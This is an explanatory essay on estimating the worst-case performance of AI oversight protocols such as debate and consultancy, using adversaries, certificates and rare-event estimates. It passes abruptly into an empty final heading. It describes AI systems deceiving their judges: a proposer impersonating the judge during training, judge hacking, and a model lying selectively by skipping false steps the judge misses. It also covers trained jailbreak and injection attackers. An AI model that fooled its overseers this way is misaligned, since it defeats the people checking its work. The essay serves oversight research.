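# Using adversaries to estimate the worst-case performance of AI oversight, compared with the opponent in AI debate

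## Why average accuracy is not enough for AI oversight

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces, either to decide whether to rely on it or to reward good work during training. The person or model that makes the final decision is the *judge*. Checking is easy when the judge knows more than the system, or can at least recognise a good answer, but it gets hard when the system is more capable than the judge. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Researchers call the problem of rewarding the right behaviour in such cases *scalable oversight*.

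*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can still contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks. Others, such as making a robot do a backflip, a person may be unable to perform but can judge by watching. In a third group, the answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice unaided. A second AI might point out a flaw, but the person then has to decide whether it is real, and the objection may have flaws of its own. The paper uses the board game Go as an example. A novice cannot rate a single move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far above human level, but can count the score if two copies of the program play the game to the end.

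An *oversight protocol* is a set of rules for getting a usable verdict from a judge in this position. The rules cover who speaks and in what order, what the judge sees, and what follows from the verdict. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, use the term more narrowly, for a method of producing a training signal for a strong AI through a weaker judge's supervision. In many experiments, the judge is a small language model that stands in for a person and costs less.

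### One question under three protocols

Suppose a judge must decide whether a starship pilot in a short story turned back because she was out of fuel or because she had lost her nerve. The second answer is correct, but the judge has not read the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on questions of this kind in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long and people in every role. The pilot example is invented, but the rules below come from their experiment.

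Under *direct judging*, the judge answers without hearing any arguments. This is close to guessing when the judge doesn't have the story. In the experiment, judges put the odds between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates before hearing any argument.

In *consultancy*, one expert who has read the story argues for a randomly assigned answer, and nobody argues back. This consultant may write up to 1,500 characters a turn, including up to 500 characters of quotations that the judge knows are verbatim. The judge can ask questions and decides when to stop. Suppose the consultant must defend the fuel answer and accurately quotes the pilot saying over the radio that the tanks are nearly dry. Three pages later, the pilot sees that the gauge reads half full, but a judge who doesn't know about the gauge is unlikely to ask about it.

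*Debate* adds a second expert. Each debater defends one of the two answers, at half the consultant's length. They write their opening statements without seeing each other's and then take turns, while the judge comments and gives a probability for each answer. The fuel debater's opponent now has a reason to quote the gauge. The fuel debater can reply that the gauge was faulty, but needs some support for that in the text. Each debater's score rises with the final probability the judge gives to that debater's answer, whether or not the answer is true.

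Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They noted that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. In the story experiment, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model using people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. But forcing the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time is rather harsh and makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues therefore added an "open" version in which the consultant defends whichever answer the same model gives when asked directly.

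Debate also has a form without assigned answers. A *proposer* writes its own answer to an open question, a *critic* responds, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this form for mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and gave the critic a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer.

### Tasks with known answers

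*Ground truth* is the correct answer, known from some source other than the judge, such as what careful readers agree happened in a story, the reference solution to a mathematics problem, or the result of running a program against its tests. Nobody can measure how often a protocol errs without ground truth, yet oversight matters most where there is none. A developer who had the right answers would train on them directly and skip the judge, as Kenton and colleagues remark in the 2026 paper. So they took a task that has answers, withheld the answers from the judge and from the training of their debaters, and used them only to score the results.

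The experimenter then has to create the judge's disadvantage. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided people and the general AI systems of the time fail. Another way is to hide from the judge a text that the debaters can read. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues also included mathematics, coding and logic questions on which the judge sees everything the debaters see and is at a disadvantage only because it is a weaker model.

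When a judge hasn't seen the story, a debater can supply the missing facts by quoting it, but quoting a program doesn't give a judge the ability to follow it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage in earlier experiments weakened once the judge could see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from supplying evidence rather than from better checking.

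Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* gives a modest reason to start with checkable tasks anyway: if training by debate cannot improve answers there, it almost certainly will not do so on tasks where correctness is hard to pin down. Success on checkable tasks is weaker evidence about how debate will perform on the harder ones. A reader of UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* asked how anyone could verify an assumed human error rate by experiment when, for many of the questions people would want to ask, there are no true answers to compare with. Collecting more mathematics problems would not remove this difficulty.

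### Verdicts, rewards and two kinds of accuracy

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two uses of an oversight protocol. It can run on a finished model to catch false statements or bad actions, or it can supply the reward in training, with the aim of making honesty the model's best policy.

A judge's verdict can be used directly, for example by someone deciding whether a piece of code is safe to run. In training, the verdict is instead converted into a reward. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes accept it, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely next time. The debate is no longer needed after training. Irving and colleagues had already noted that at test time the players can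 stop after stating their answers.

In a companion post to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. They would count the protocol as working even if the critic lies, provided the proposer's first answer is correct and aligned.

Two measures of success need separate names. *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge's verdict matches the truth, and *proposer accuracy* is how often the proposer's answer is correct. If a proposer solves 60 of 100 problems and the judge never errs, judge accuracy is 100% and proposer accuracy is 60%. If training then raises the proposer to 80 correct answers while the judge comes to accept every answer, judge accuracy falls to 80% even though the answers have improved. This change hurts someone who relies on the verdicts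 but helps someone who only wants to deploy the proposer. Arcadia Alignment treats proposer accuracy as the measure that ultimately matters for training, whereas the earlier studies it builds on measured judge accuracy.

The proposer in that example was lucky to improve, because training against a judge that accepts everything gives it no incentive to do so. *Judge hacking* means gaining the judge's approval through the judge's errors rather than by being right. It can happen without intent, because training strengthens whatever scores well, and a wrong answer that the judge accepts scores as well as a right one. The typical sign is that the proposer's win rate rises while its accuracy falls. In the 2026 training runs without a critic, for instance, the proposer began inserting commentary that impersonated the judge. A critic can also hack the judge by getting it to reject sound answers.

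In training, a judge does more harm by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues note that the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. Both errors lower a single accuracy figure by the same amount.

### The cases a misleading model would choose

Both accuracies are averages, so they depend on who picked the cases. Suppose a judge is tested on 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong. It accepts all the right answers and rejects 150 of the wrong ones, so it is right 95% of the time. But the 50 wrong answers it accepts all leave out a step that is false, and the judge accepts every answer of this type.

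Next, the same judge evaluates a model that has found this weakness and aims to get certain false answers accepted. The model answers 990 questions correctly. On the remaining ten, where a false answer serves its purpose, it gives one and leaves a false step out of its argument.

| | Ordinary test | Misleading model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (judge accepts all) | 800 | 990 |
| Wrong answers with a visible error (judge rejects all) | 150 | 0 |
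| Wrong answers with a skipped false step (judge accepts all) | 50 | 10 |
| Judge accuracy | 95% | 99% |
| Share of wrong answers caught | 75% | 0% |

The judge is the same in both columns, and its accuracy has gone up even though it caught no errors. The ordinary test weighted each type of error by how often it happened to occur, but a model that chooses when to make an error need not keep to those proportions.

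The example depends on the errors having a pattern. If the judge let through one wrong answer in four at random, the misleading model would have no pattern to exploit, and on average seven or eight of its ten false answers would fail. Real judges' errors do have patterns. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, and the language-model judge in the 2026 debate experiments favored long critiques.

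Even a model that is not scheming can make mistakes that the judge tends to miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do research under human review, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, because training weeds out the others. Optimisation pressure here means how hard training or selection pushes a system to score well with its reviewers.

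A protocol can have high accuracy even when it provides no oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a deliberately useless protocol, OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. OpenTrust is accurate because current models mostly argue for correct answers. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer to measure how much better an AI scores by arguing for the true answer than for the false one, a difference that is zero under OpenTrust because the judge believes either answer.

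According to *Low stakes alignment*, average accuracy is good enough when the payoff from any single decision is small and developers can keep collecting data and retraining before anything irreversible happens. A model that recommends films probably meets these conditions, but one that writes the access controls for a power grid does not, because a single flaw that the overseer accepts could do serious damage.

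For the power grid, someone has to search for the skipped steps. A *test adversary* is an agent that an experimenter places in a protocol to try to make it reach the wrong outcome. If a capable adversary searches hard and seldom succeeds, that is some evidence about *worst-case performance*, the protocol's lowest possible performance over a stated set of inputs, agent policies or arguments.

Debate already contains an adversary, but its goal differs from that of a test adversary. A *debate opponent* is rewarded for defeating the other player, whichever of them is right. When the other player gives a wrong answer, the opponent therefore has good reason to expose the flaw, while a test adversary would keep quiet about it or praise the answer. When the answer is right, the two may behave exactly alike, each trying to talk the judge out of it. When can a developer use an adversary to learn about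 the cases a misleading model would choose, and can a debate opponent serve as that adversary?

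## Stating which worst case is meant

The worst case for an oversight protocol might be an unlucky question, a hostile model or an unusually persuasive argument. A protocol can withstand one of these and fail against another, so a test's designer has to choose which to measure. Let P be the protocol and x a question. The agent's *policy*, written π, is the rule that determines what the agent writes in any situation. U(P, π, x) is 1 if the protocol reaches the right outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Models and judges often act partly at random, and then U is the probability of the right outcome.

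The worst-case score depends on which outcomes count as right. If an outcome is right whenever the agent's answer is correct, a policy that always answers wrongly scores 0 under every protocol, even one with a perfect judge. The minimum over policies is then 0 however good the oversight is. A test adversary therefore needs a definition based on the verdict, in which U is 1 when the judge accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. A developer who cares about proposer accuracy can keep the first definition, but must then consider only policies that training with this judge might produce.

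### Four quantities

In the table, D is the distribution of questions the developer expects in use, and Q is the set of questions the safety claim covers. Π is a set of policies. A is a set of things an agent could write about a single question, such as all texts of up to 1,500 characters.

| Quantity | Definition | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | Mean of U(P, π, x) over x drawn from D | A given model makes ordinary mistakes, none of them very costly |
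| Minimum over questions | Lowest U(P, π, x) for x in Q | A given model meets a rare question, or a user picks one, on which oversight fails |
| Minimum over policies | Lowest value, for π in Π, of the mean of U(P, π, x) over D | Training has produced a model that works against the judge |
| Minimum over arguments | Lowest U(P, a, x) for a in A, with x fixed | A model finds the most convincing case for a wrong verdict on one important question |

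The minimum over questions is very strict. If U is always 0 or 1, a single failure anywhere in Q makes the minimum 0. A comment on the forum post *worst case thinking in ai alignment* points to a compromise, quantile performance, which engineers use when they report how slow a website is for the slowest 1% of requests. For oversight, it would be the level that the protocol meets on, say, 99% of questions. This measure is reasonable when failures are accidents, but a model that chooses when to fail can put all its failures in the remaining 1%.

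In practice, the minimum over questions depends on how many questions a model handles. If a failure occurs on one question in 100,000, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 1% chance of catching it, while a service that answers a million questions will produce about ten such failures on average. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) showed how to predict failures in large-scale use from a much smaller test. They estimated the probability that a model produces a particular bad output for each query, and found that the highest probability in a sample grows predictably with the sample's size. Their forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. This method assumes that later questions resemble earlier ones, which is reasonable for ordinary users but not for someone deliberately trying to make the model fail.

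The minimum over policies seems to be the right quantity for a misleading model, but searching for it can miss a model that lies selectively. The misleading model in the earlier example raised the judge's accuracy because it lied on only ten questions in a thousand, although U was 0 on those ten, which were the ones that mattered. A search for the policy with the lowest average would instead select a clumsier model that lies all the time and often gets caught. To find the selective liar, a tester can take the mean only over questions where a wrong verdict would do serious harm, or minimise over policies and questions together.

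The minimum over arguments keeps the question fixed, so the truth stays fixed and the tester always knows which verdict is right. In an interactive protocol, *a* has to include the agent's replies to whatever the judge asks, and in debate the definition must also state whether the minimum covers the other player. If Π contains every possible policy, the worst policy makes the worst argument on each question, so the minimum over policies equals the average over D of the minimum over arguments. With a smaller Π, the minimum over policies can only be the same or higher, because Π may not contain a policy that makes the worst argument on every question.

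The minimum therefore depends heavily on the choice of Π and A. If A includes every string, the minimum may come from gibberish that happens to make a language-model judge fail and that no foreseeable model would write. If A includes only the arguments that today's models produce in response to ordinary requests, the minimum will look reassuring but mean little. The same choice arises in a different setting in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017), which seeks the worst average loss over every data distribution within a stated distance of the original one and notes that the choice of set affects both the guarantee and whether it can be computed.

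### Replacing the minimum with a search

A is too large to check completely. Even with an alphabet of 27 symbols, there are more than 10^2,000 texts of 1,500 characters. An adversary replaces the minimum over A with a search. It tries a policy, measures how often the judge is wrong, changes the policy, and keeps the most damaging one it finds.

Call the set of policies that it tried T. Every policy in T also belongs to Π, and the minimum over part of a set can't be lower than the minimum over the whole set. So:

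true worst case = minimum over Π ≤ minimum over T = performance against the adversary found

Testing with adversaries can refute a safety claim but can't prove one. Suppose a developer claims that the judge is right at least 90% of the time against any policy in Π. If an adversary in Π lowers the judge's accuracy to 70%, the claim is false. If the strongest adversary found only lowers it to 97%, the claim could still be false, because another policy in Π could lower it further, even to 0%.

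Even the refutation holds only if the policy belongs to Π and the tester's answer key is correct. An adversary's win by editing the judge's instructions, for example, is not evidence about a model that can't edit them. And if the adversary tries hundreds of policies on small samples, the one that looks most damaging will have been selected partly by luck, so the measured oversight performance can fall below the true worst case. Testing that policy again on new questions corrects for this.

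Image classifiers provide the clearest example of a search that stopped too early. The usual attack on them, *projected gradient descent*, computes how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, moves every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and pulls back any change that exceeds a set limit. It repeats this many times, often from several random starting points. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, ran the attack on a handwritten eight, allowing each pixel to change by up to a tenth of the full brightness range. After 200 steps from each of ten starting points, the network classified the worst image the attack had found as an eight. An exhaustive search within the same limit found an image that the network classified as a two.

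Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call this gap *obscurity* in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They define *adversarial risk* as the average, over data points, of the greatest loss that any input near the point can cause. A real test measures the loss that one particular adversary causes, so it tends to underestimate adversarial risk. The difference between the two is the model's obscurity to that adversary. In terms of performance, it is the measured score minus the true minimum, and it is large when there are many failures that the adversary can't find.

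They then attacked several published defences with a search that doesn't need the network's exact gradients because it estimates them from random trial changes. One defence, which cleans noise out of images, fell from 75% accuracy to 0%. Another, PixelDefend, fell from 75% to below 10%. A network trained on attacked images started at only 47%, but the search did not lower it appreciably. Anyone choosing by the original scores would have picked the wrong defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with language models. Its attacks broke 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success near zero.

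Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether an evaluation would detect harmful inputs if the model had any, which a tester can ask without knowing the true minimum. One way to check this for an oversight protocol is to plant a known weakness in the judge and see whether the adversary finds it. If the adversary misses the planted weakness, its failure to find others is little evidence that there are none.

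### Training against the search

The network that held at 47% used a method from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It treats robustness as two nested optimisation problems. Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, L the loss, and S the set of changes δ that an attacker may make:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

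The inner problem is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that most harms the current network's performance. The outer problem is the defence, which adjusts the parameters to improve the network's performance on the changed images. *Adversarial training* alternates between the two. The oversight version would search for a protocol, or a judge within it, that maximises the minimum of U over Π.

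If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack in S can fool the network. That guarantee covers nothing outside S, and it depends on having solved the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues gave some evidence that they had come close. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists their attack will resist any attack that uses only gradients. But they acknowledged that isolated, much worse points might exist, and the eight that became a two shows that gradient attacks can miss such points. Arguments are also harder to search than pixels, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts and changing one may alter everything that follows.

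### Proofs and estimates

A proof limits the worst case from the other side. A *certificate* is a figure that the true worst case provably can't fall below, so the truth lies between it and the adversary's result:

certificate ≤ true worst case ≤ performance against the adversary found

If a certificate guarantees that a judge's accuracy is at least 60%, and the best adversary lowers it to 70%, the true worst case is between those two figures. Sinha and colleagues' method gives such a certificate for the worst average loss, but only for smooth networks and small to moderate changes in the data. They also proved that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit. This means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow.

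Verification methods deal with this difficulty in two ways. *Complete* methods give the exact answer but may have to enumerate every possibility, while *incomplete* methods compute a looser bound quickly. The interval method that Gowal and colleagues used replaces every pixel with a range of values and calculates the range that each layer of the network could output. If the lowest possible score for "eight" is above the highest possible score for every other digit, no allowed change can alter the answer. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

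They measured success by *verified error*, the share of test images for which they couldn't rule out a successful attack. Their best result for handwritten digits was 2.23%, with changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range. For small colour photographs it was 67.96%, with a limit about a third as large. For a shrunken version of ImageNet, a far more varied photo collection, it was 93.87% with a still smaller limit, on the largest model anyone had verified to a meaningful degree at the time. When their exact solver ran out of time on a digit or a small photograph, they tried a simplified version of the problem. If that gave no answer either, they counted the image as a failure, so any mistake made the network look worse than it was, whereas a search for attacks that runs out of time can make a network look better than it is.

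Correct behavior is harder to define formally for oversight than for an image classifier. "No other digit scores higher than eight" can be written as a short inequality, but nobody has a formula for "the judge reaches the right verdict", least of all when the judge is a person. Proofs about debate avoid needing one by making assumptions about the judge.

Between finding a failure and proving that none exists, a third option is to estimate how likely one is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways of doing this on small language models, for outputs too rare to turn up in random samples. One searches for inputs that cause the rare output and corrects for the bias this introduces. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolates, so it needs no example of the failure. The search method did better,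 and both beat plain sampling. Training a model to lower such an estimate would generalise adversarial training, which can only use failures that someone has found. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by splitting a rare event into stages. If an output must pass six thresholds, and one in ten of the outputs that reach each threshold passes it, the estimate is one in a million, but no stage needs an enormous sample.

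### Christiano's account

In 2018, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote that year's debate proposal, wrote that he wanted systems that may fail on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability, but never too badly. He was mainly concerned with failures in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful, and he thought the task was more hopeful if it left out plain incompetence. He discussed three kinds of technique for improving worst-case performance: adversarial training, verification, and looking inside the model, now usually called interpretability.

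Christiano thought the problem with adversarial training is that some failures will always escape the adversary, however hard it searches. In his simple model, finding the Nth failure takes 2 to the power of N seconds, so a thousand times more computing finds only about ten more failures. The real world is much more complex than any training procedure, and the remaining failures will eventually occur there. One remedy is to make the adversary's job easier, and Christiano saw verification as a case of this. The adversary can also use moves that no real input could produce, chosen to make the search easy to complete. If it still can't cause a failure, no real input can. The interval method does this by allowing combinations of values inside the network that no actual image would generate.

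Verification also needs a statement of what counts as failure. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification and checking a fast model against it. A reader replied that verification usually takes a vast number of queries to the specification, which is a problem when each query is slow.

Interpretability could let researchers look for the machinery behind an intelligent, harmful act without guessing the input that would set it off. Training can only make a model competent at things it does during training, so that machinery should already be running on the training data, though under other conditions. Christiano warned against repeatedly training away whatever researchers find, since this could leave only the failures that people don't understand.

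The strongest objection is that the adversary has to find every kind of failure, while a catastrophe needs only one that it missed. The reader who raised this thought that an adversary with enough extra information might succeed, but that it would be very hard to *know* that it had. That seems right, and it is the same limit as in the inequality above. When an adversary stops finding failures, there may be none left or it may be unable to find the rest, and the score is the same in both cases.

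Christiano's account also assumes that the overseer is considerably smarter than the model and can recognise a catastrophic output when shown one. A test of oversight can't assume this, because its purpose is to find cases where the overseer approves a bad output. One proposal is to test the overseer on a substitute failure that is about as hard to get past the overseer as the real one, but that experimenters can identify without relying on the overseer.

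### Trained attackers since 2025

In 2018, adversaries mostly changed pixels. AI companies now train language models to attack other language models, usually to make them comply with harmful requests or obey instructions hidden in material they read. These attacks target a model's defences rather than a judge's verdict, but the reasoning behind the bound is the same.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a defender together at Meta. They then tested one of the defenders with four attack methods on the same set of harmful requests. It failed 7.2%, 10.0%, 11.3% and 25.3% of the time, depending on the method. The 25.3% came from a method that writes unreadable strings, which Paulus and colleagues had deliberately left out of the attacks their defender should withstand. Whether that result counts against the defender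 depends on whether the stated set of attacks includes unreadable text.

They also found that an adversary needs a carefully chosen goal. They argue that if they had rewarded the attacker for anything the defender did badly, it would have learned to confuse the defender into writing nonsense, which is easier than getting it to do harm. An oversight test could go wrong in the same way. An adversary rewarded for any wrong verdict may concentrate on getting the judge to reject sound answers, and the test would then not show whether the judge accepts false ones.

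In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft trained the same defender against attackers of two sizes. With the larger attacker, the defender's failure rate fell from 8.1% to 4.7% on one standard benchmark and from 31.7% to 21.2% on another, but only from 25.7% to 24.0% on a collection of jailbreak prompts in a different style. The attackers settled on a narrow range of approaches during training, which may be why the defender stayed weak against other kinds of attack. Two techniques meant to keep the attackers' output varied didn't solve the problem, because they encouraged varied wording and left the dominant strategy in place.

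In the largest effort of this kind, OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with roughly as much compute as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. Early runs against a single defender produced the same narrowing that Microsoft saw, so they trained the attacker against many defenders at once, and it learned to look for each one's weakness. On scenarios it had not trained on, it succeeded more often than human testers had. It therefore searches much better than anything Christiano could have counted on in 2018, and because it works on new targets, testers don't need to start over with each model.

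Fewer than 4% of this attacker's attacks succeeded when OpenAI used it against GPT-5.6 in such scenarios. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks by the same attacker, which is a reason to expect a low rate. When whole categories of attacks and tasks were held out of its training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved" and note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not. They also limited what the attacker could change, typically to a single document or tool result that the target would read. The measured rate is therefore a minimum for the best attacker within those limits, and it sets no limit on how often an attacker who can change two documents would succeed.

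## Placing the adversary outside the protocol or inside it

An attacker such as GPT-Red is outside the system it attacks. Its makers choose its goal and count its successes, and the system can run without it. A test adversary for an oversight protocol is also outside the protocol. It may take the role of a player, but its goal is set by the tester rather than by the protocol's rules. In debate, the rules themselves include an adversary. The judge reads what the critic writes, and the critic's success lowers the proposer's reward. Because the two kinds of adversary have different goals, their successes must be interpreted differently.

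### Debate as a max-min problem

Suppose the proposer gives an answer *a* and the critic replies with a critique *c*. Let J(a, c) be the judge's score for the answer after reading both, from 0 to 1. The critic sees the answer first and looks for the critique that lowers its score the most. A proposer who expects this will choose the answer that keeps the highest score under the worst critique:

value of the debate = maximum over a of [ minimum over c of J(a, c) ]

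Without a critic, the inner minimum disappears and the proposer simply gives whichever answer looks best to the judge on its own.

Irving and colleagues wrote the two-step debate as the logical statement that there is an x such that, for every y, the judge says yes to x and y together. If the judge's verdict J can only be 0 or 1, its max-min value is 1 exactly when that statement is true. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. If the judge can rank any two destinations, a proposer who names anything but the best one loses, because the critic can name a better one.

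The formula assumes perfect play. A real critic has to search, as a test adversary does, and may miss the most damaging critique, so the resulting score can be higher than the true minimum.

Like debate, adversarial training nests one optimisation inside another, but its loss compares the network's output with the correct label. Any attack that raises the loss therefore makes the network do worse against a fixed standard. The debate formula uses the judge's opinion instead of a correct label, so debate can run on questions whose answers nobody knows, but the critic can also win without the protocol having made an error.

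### One question, two answers

An invented example shows what the inner minimum does. A factory's pump is leaking, and the judge has to approve a repair. One proposed answer, replacing the seal, sounds sensible but is wrong. The other, realigning the shaft, is right. Without a critic, the wrong answer scores 0.90 and the right one 0.80.

Now a critic attacks each answer as strongly as it can. It attacks the wrong answer, the seal, by quoting a maintenance log which shows that a mechanic fitted a new seal last month and the leak was back in two days. That answer drops to 0.30. The only objection the critic can find to the right answer, realignment, is that the measurements are a month old. That answer drops to 0.60, so the proposer does better by giving the right answer.

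The critic then finds another way to attack the right answer, falsely claiming that the manufacturer forbids realigning this model. The judge can't check this claim, and the right answer falls to 0.20.

| Critic | Wrong answer | Right answer | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 | Wrong |
| Uses the strongest genuine objections | 0.30 | 0.60 | Right |
| Also has a spurious objection to the right answer | 0.30 | 0.20 | Wrong |
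| Uses genuine objections but misses the maintenance log | 0.85 | 0.60 | Wrong |

The wrong answer starts 0.10 ahead, so the critic has to lower its score by at least 0.10 more than it lowers the right answer's. The genuine objections lower the wrong answer's score by 0.60 and the right answer's by 0.20, which is enough. The spurious objection lowers the right answer's score by another 0.40. Both answers have then lost 0.60 in total, so the wrong answer is ahead again.

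In the last row, the critic does not lie but is too weak to find the flaw. Debate can therefore fail because the critic is bad at attacking wrong answers or because it is good at attacking right ones. In testing, a stronger adversary brings the measured score closer to the true worst case, so more search is always useful. In debate, however, a stronger critic lowers the scores of both right and wrong answers, and whether the proposer's best choice improves depends on which fall further.

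Even the successful critic in the second row, which improved the proposer's choice, made the judge less accurate about the right repair. If the scores are probabilities of acceptance, the judge now rejects that repair 40% of the time, compared with 20% without a critic.

### What a critic's win means

Suppose again that J is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. The probability of a correct verdict is then J when the answer is right and 1 − J when it is wrong. A test adversary playing the critic tries to minimize that probability, so it tries to lower J when the answer is right and raise J when it is wrong. A debate opponent tries to lower J whether the answer is right or wrong.

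A third goal is to make the judge reach the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried second players with each of the three goals in their 2026 experiments. The usual critic received more reward when the judge rejected the answer. They prompted another player to lead the judge to the incorrect verdict, whether that meant accepting or rejecting the answer. They used reference answers to reward a third for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and it learned only slowly.

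| Second player | When the answer is right | When the answer is wrong | Does its reward require an answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate opponent | Argues for rejection | Argues for rejection | No |
| Test adversary | Argues for rejection | Argues for acceptance | Yes |
| Critic rewarded for correct verdicts | Argues for acceptance | Argues for rejection | Yes |

The critic is the test adversary when the answer is true, but the proposer takes that role when the answer is wrong, because the proposer then gains from a wrong verdict. Without an answer key, nobody can say for certain which of them is the adversary.

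Irving and colleagues saw an advantage in debate rewarding nobody for fooling the human. A developer who gave such a reward would need to know in advance what fooling the human means, and would be training an agent to deceive. They also rejected the idea of rewarding both players whenever both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty to start from, so the players could agree on a consistent lie.

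A critic's win rate is a poor measure of how often the protocol fails. Suppose the proposer's answer is right in 60 of 100 debates and the critic wins 40. If the critic won the 40 debates in which the answer was wrong, the judge made no mistakes. If it won 40 debates in which the answer was right, the judge rejected 40 right answers and accepted all 40 wrong ones, so judge accuracy is 20%.

A tester who has the correct answers can separate the two cases. The critic's wins against right answers give the rate of false rejections, and the proposer's wins with wrong answers give the rate of false acceptances. The rate of false acceptances matters more in training, but ordinary debates provide less evidence about it as the proposer improves. If the proposer is right 95 times in 100, the judge could have accepted something false in only five of those debates.

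The tester can get more evidence by assigning someone to lie. The game Irving and colleagues proposed lets both players argue for the same answer, but in their own experiments they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. They reasoned that if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a player trained to play optimally would become honest. With the roles fixed, the liar can win only by causing a wrong verdict, so its goal as a debate opponent is the same as its goal as a test adversary.

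### Ought's trials with honest and malicious experts

The nonprofit Ought moved the adversary inside the protocol when it changed its experiments in 2019. Ought was studying whether people who each see only a small part of a problem can solve it together. At first its participants split a task into smaller tasks, handed those to others and combined the results, which Ought called *factored generation*. But any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree of work. Ought could have let experts answer whole branches at once and expanded only the hardest ones. Adversaries could have chosen which branches to expand, and would have won by finding a case where the decomposition didn't work.

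Such an adversary is outside the method it attacks, and the method fails whenever the adversary wins. But Ought noticed that this arrangement was already close to *factored evaluation*, in which participants break down the work of checking an answer instead of the work of producing it. Ought moved to factored evaluation in March 2019, partly for that reason. Checking is also often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku, and if experts can already produce good answers, those answers don't need to be rebuilt from small pieces.

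Irving and colleagues had described a similar step the year before. In *amplification*, a method related to debate, one component splits a hard question into subquestions by imitating people. The researchers suggested training that component as an adversary to expose inconsistencies in the answers. The component could then find checks no person would have thought of.

In Ought's new trials, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review and offered different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a wrong but plausible answer. Neither could lie about what the review said or where a quotation came from. The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. Each question started a new round, in which a different judge saw two expert answers to that question and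 again had to pick the honest one. The process ended when a judge chose without asking another question.

The trials didn't show that the method worked reliably. Ought had expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people played and got feedback, but many of the strategies that emerged worked only for these rules and reviews. One was to ask the experts which procedure the judge should use and then follow it. Ought thought several strategies were promising but that none was sufficient.

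The trees were still too large. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments covering 42 subquestions for more than two months, and no judge picked an answer to the original question. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agreed to explore a single path down the tree and yield to each other's answers everywhere else.

Participants also made careless mistakes, such as misreading a question, and a malicious expert could win because of one. Such wins are real failures of the protocol with those participants, but they are weak evidence about whether an honest expert has an advantage over a dishonest one when the judges are paying attention. Ought planned to reduce these mistakes by giving each subtask to several people and having them vote.

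### What the critic may say

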